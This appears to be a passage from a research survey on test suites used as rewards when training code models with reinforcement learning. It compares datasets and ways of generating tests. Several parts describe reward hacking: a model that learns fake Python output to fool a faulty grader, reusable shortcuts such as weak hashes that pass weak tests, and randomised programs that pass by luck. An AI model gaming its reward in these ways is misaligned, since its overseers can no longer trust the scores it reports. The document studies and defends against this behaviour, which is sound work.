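With ten attempts, the model trained on HardTests solved 68 problems, compared with 60 for the one trained on TACO and 59 before training. With one attempt, it solved only about one more problem than before training. Better tests seem to have helped the model find a correct solution occasionally rather than reliably. This is unusual, because rewarding successful programs is normally expected to improve the first attempt most.

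He and colleagues also used their tests to choose examples for ordinary fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given solutions. They trained Qwen3-4B on its own programs for about 5,000 problems. When the programs had passed the tests, the model's ten-attempt score rose to 60.00 per cent, but when they had failed, it fell to 54.92. The average success per attempt dropped in both cases, to 36 per cent with passing programs and 34 per cent with failing ones, so filtering by the tests helped, but not enough to make the fine-tuning worthwhile for a single attempt.

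### Tests aimed at sampled programs

*EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) improved its tests in rounds. For each problem, it collected 64 programs from eight open models, including Qwen3-4B, which it later trained. It then prompted a language model with five of these programs and their test results to write new tests. In one variant, the five included strong programs and some that failed in very different ways, and the new tests were meant to catch mistakes that the old ones missed. In the other, the programs had nearly identical results, and the model had to write tests that some would pass and others fail.

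After three rounds, the average number of tests per problem had risen from 11 to 35, and the share of sampled programs that passed had fallen from 43.80 to 31.22 per cent. Ruan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the tests from each round. Its average score on four coding benchmarks was 44.8 before training, 46.6 after training with the initial tests, and 47.2, 48.5 and 49.0 with the tests from rounds one, two and three. A steady rise over three rounds is less likely to be due to chance than a single difference between two runs.

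The falling pass rate is weaker evidence, because faulty tests would lower it too. As a safeguard, Ruan and colleagues discard any test that fewer than 10 per cent of the sampled programs pass. On a hard problem, this rule can remove the best tests. If only five of the 64 programs are correct, a test that exactly those five pass has a pass rate of 8 per cent, so the rule discards it.

The largest of these models, Qwen3-32B, appears in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*. The experiment used about 3,300 problems of moderate difficulty from CodeContests+ and limited every method to about 40 tests per problem, so extra tests can't explain its results. The new dataset, RobustTests, contains tests that a language model wrote after seeing wrong programs. A selection step then groups tests that break the same programs and takes some from each group.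 With an all-or-nothing reward, the LiveCodeBench scores were:

| Tests | Score |
|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 65.41% |
| Varied selection from the old tests | 66.91% |
| New tests without the selection step | 66.82% |
| New tests with the selection step | 67.84% |

Choosing more varied tests from the existing ones raised the score by 1.5 points, and adding the targeted tests raised it by another 0.9. The stepwise reward brought the final score to 68.39 per cent.

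Unlike contest hacks, these targeted tests were aimed at wrong programs that the old suite already caught, because the system kept only those that passed some of the old tests and failed others. The new tests may also catch programs that the old suite accepted, but the system didn't target any of those.

The result for HardTests in the same experiment was less encouraging. When the researchers rebuilt its method with 40 tests per problem, the trained model scored 65.25 per cent, no better than with CodeContests+.

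### When weak tests do little harm

Zhang ran the most careful comparison and found almost no benefit from stricter tests. Zhang trained two versions of the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 short Python exercises from MBPP. One version got its reward from the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other from about 105 automatically generated tests. The setups were otherwise identical. Zhang repeated each with five random seeds and fixed the main analysis in advance.

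The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Yet on 292 new exercises, the model trained with strict tests did only 0.20 points better than the model trained with weak tests, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the strict tests and confirmed that 48 per cent were wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the strict tests.

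Other experiments show that accepting wrong answers can ruin training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) trained models to add decimal numbers using a deliberately faulty grader. When the grader rejected some correct answers, training was usually slower but ended at about the same level. When it accepted answers that were close but wrong, nearly every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and the model stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation Python code with an arbitrary result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

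Gupta and Joshi attribute such differences to whether the model can find the error and repeat it. In Zhang's experiment, the share of wrong programs among the rewarded ones didn't grow over 400 steps. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and even on the exercise with the most persistent error, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so there was no general trick to learn.

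An overflow hash or a greedy rule is easier to reuse, because the same few lines work on many contest problems, so it is probably closer to the close-answer case than to Zhang's scattered mistakes. It would probably lead to a plateau, because the shortcut earns full reward and training would not push the model to replace it. But none of these experiments tracked a particular contest shortcut through training.

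### What else changed along with the tests

The table gives the gain for a single attempt in each comparison.

| Stronger tests | Weaker tests | Gain in points | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ with hacks | CodeContests+ | 2.8 | More tests, repaired validators and checkers |
| HardTests | TACO | 2.5 | Kind, size and number of tests, checkers |
| EvolveCoder, round 3 | EvolveCoder, round 0 | 2.4 | Three times as many tests, 15% more problems |
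| RobustTests | CodeContests+ | 2.4 | A more varied selection |
| Extra MBPP tests | Original MBPP tests | 0.2 | 34 times as many tests |

In *CodeHacker*, the repaired checkers alone raised both the TPR and the TNR on problems with several right answers, so some of the gain may come from correct programs no longer failing. The same is true of HardTests, whose tests accepted 92 per cent of the correct programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, compared with 79 per cent for TACO. A model that gets no reward for one in five of its correct programs will learn less, however well the tests catch wrong ones.

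A better experiment would change only the tests, training one model with extra random tests and another with the same number of targeted ones. Zhang's margin of error with five seeds was less than one point, so a similar design on contest problems could detect a gain of 2.5 points.

### A fixed store of hacks or new ones

A fixed store of hacks takes little compute to use, and the designer can check every hack carefully before training. The reward is also defined the same way throughout training, so a rise in it is easier to interpret. But the store covers only known mistakes, and the model may learn a shortcut that no stored hack breaks.

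*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) generates new tests throughout training. One model writes programs, and a second reads each program and writes five tests for it. The second model gets a higher reward when its tests are valid and the program fails them. Wang, Yan and colleagues use separate models because a single model could raise its own reward by writing easy tests for its programs. With models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, they report results that match or exceed those from training on fixed human-written tests. They say such suites typically have three to five tests per problem, so the results don't compare their method with training on a large store of hacks.

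Their system also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed, but it deletes a test once the current programs pass it, so that test can't catch the mistake if it returns later. Keeping a small sample of the deleted tests would prevent this with little extra computation. Another weakness for contest problems is that the system accepts any input on which the reference solution runs without an error, even though such an input may be illegal.

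Attacking every program is affordable with an attacker as cheap as Arbiter. One pass through 3,300 problems with eight programs each produces 26,400 programs. At the prices in the earlier section on generating hacks, the attacker's output would cost about $120 with Arbiter and about $7,700 with GPT-5.5. Programs that fail the stored tests already get no reward, so the attacker can skip them, which lowers the cost.

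A sensible compromise is to attack a sample of accepted programs every few hundred steps, check the successful hacks and add them to the store. Every program in a group should then be run on the same tests. Otherwise, a program may get a lower reward just because it was attacked more heavily.

If the store of hacks is out of date, the training reward keeps rising while a fresh attacker breaks a growing share of the accepted programs. If new hacks are faulty or too hard, more and more groups get no reward, and known correct programs may start to fail. We can't tell these cases from normal progress by the training reward alone, since adding good hacks also lowers it. Gupta and Joshi recommend tracking a trusted reward alongside the training reward, and measuring the grader's errors on the model's own programs at the start and end of training.

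### How many tests to run

Running those 26,400 programs once with 40 tests per problem takes up to 1.06 million test runs. At a tenth of a second each, that is 29 hours on one processor, or 147 hours with 200 tests per problem. Slow programs take longer, because each may run until the time limit.

An all-or-nothing grader can stop at the first failure, so starting with the tests that break the most programs saves time. Partial credit requires running every test. This is a practical argument for the all-or-nothing rule if a suite contains many large inputs.

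Generating more tests catches more mistakes but also produces more faulty tests. For RobustTests, the validators rejected about 30 per cent of roughly 200 generated tests per problem, and a manual check found that about 10 per cent of those they accepted were still illegal. The stepwise reward helped more when the tests were less reliable, adding 1.2 points to the LiveCodeBench score without the validators and 0.55 with them. Partial credit is therefore easier to justify when designers can't check the tests well, despite its weakness in groups without a correct program.

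A designer can run a large, slow test suite once to find the problems where weak tests let wrong programs through, and then add tests only to those problems. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the model and counted how many of those that passed the weak tests failed the strict ones. This small check predicted where the weak tests would later reward failing programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 of 250 exercises it flagged, 46 per cent of the rewarded programs failed the strict tests, compared with 2 per cent on the rest.

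When training uses too few tests per problem, the model's programs pass those tests much more often than they pass a larger suite for the same problems. Adding many similar tests slows training without changing which programs pass.

### Whether to include anti-hash tests

A string-hashing program with a fixed base and prime would pass most contests if nobody hacked it. Rejecting it in training may seem too strict, especially if the developers will judge the model on ordinary contest tests, because the model could switch from a short method that works there to a longer one that it often gets wrong. On the other hand, the program does fail on some legal inputs, and a safe version needs only a random base and a large prime.

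The Thue–Morse test is still worth including. For other hashes, searching a few thousand of the model's programs before training, and again from time to time, will show whether the model uses any constants often enough to justify a test.

An anti-hash test provides no training signal if all eight programs in a group use the breakable hash. They all get a reward of 1 without the test and 0 with it, so every advantage is zero either way. The test helps only if the model sometimes writes a safe version. If it never does, the designer can mention the safe method in some prompts or fine-tune the model on a few examples.

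Without tests that break weak hashes, the share of accepted programs that use such hashes may grow while the reward looks normal. If the designer adds these tests too early, many string problems stop yielding any reward.

### Programs that use random numbers

The simplest policy for randomised programs is to run each one once and accept that some wrong ones will pass by luck. Gupta and Joshi support this to some extent, since in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues the model didn't learn to exploit an error that worked only half of the time. But with a correct grader that model learned to solve about 86 per cent of the sums, so solving them earned more reward than exploiting the error would have. On a problem that the model solves correctly in one attempt out of ten, a program that passes by luck half of the time would earn, on average, five times as much reward as an honest attempt.

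Running the suite three times separates well-designed randomised programs from those that pass by luck. The earlier program, with a 1 per cent chance of failing each of 100 tests, has a 37 per cent chance of passing one run but only a 5 per cent chance of passing all three. A well-designed program still passes all three more than 99 per cent of the time. Only programs that use random numbers and have already passed once need the extra runs.

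The grader could instead force every program to use the same seed to make verdicts repeatable, but an attacker could then predict a good program's random choices and break it. This policy therefore doesn't work with hacks written against current programs.

The designer can check whether luck is distorting the reward by rerunning a sample of accepted programs with new random seeds. If many of them fail, and the model uses random numbers more often as training goes on, the grader needs to run each program several times.
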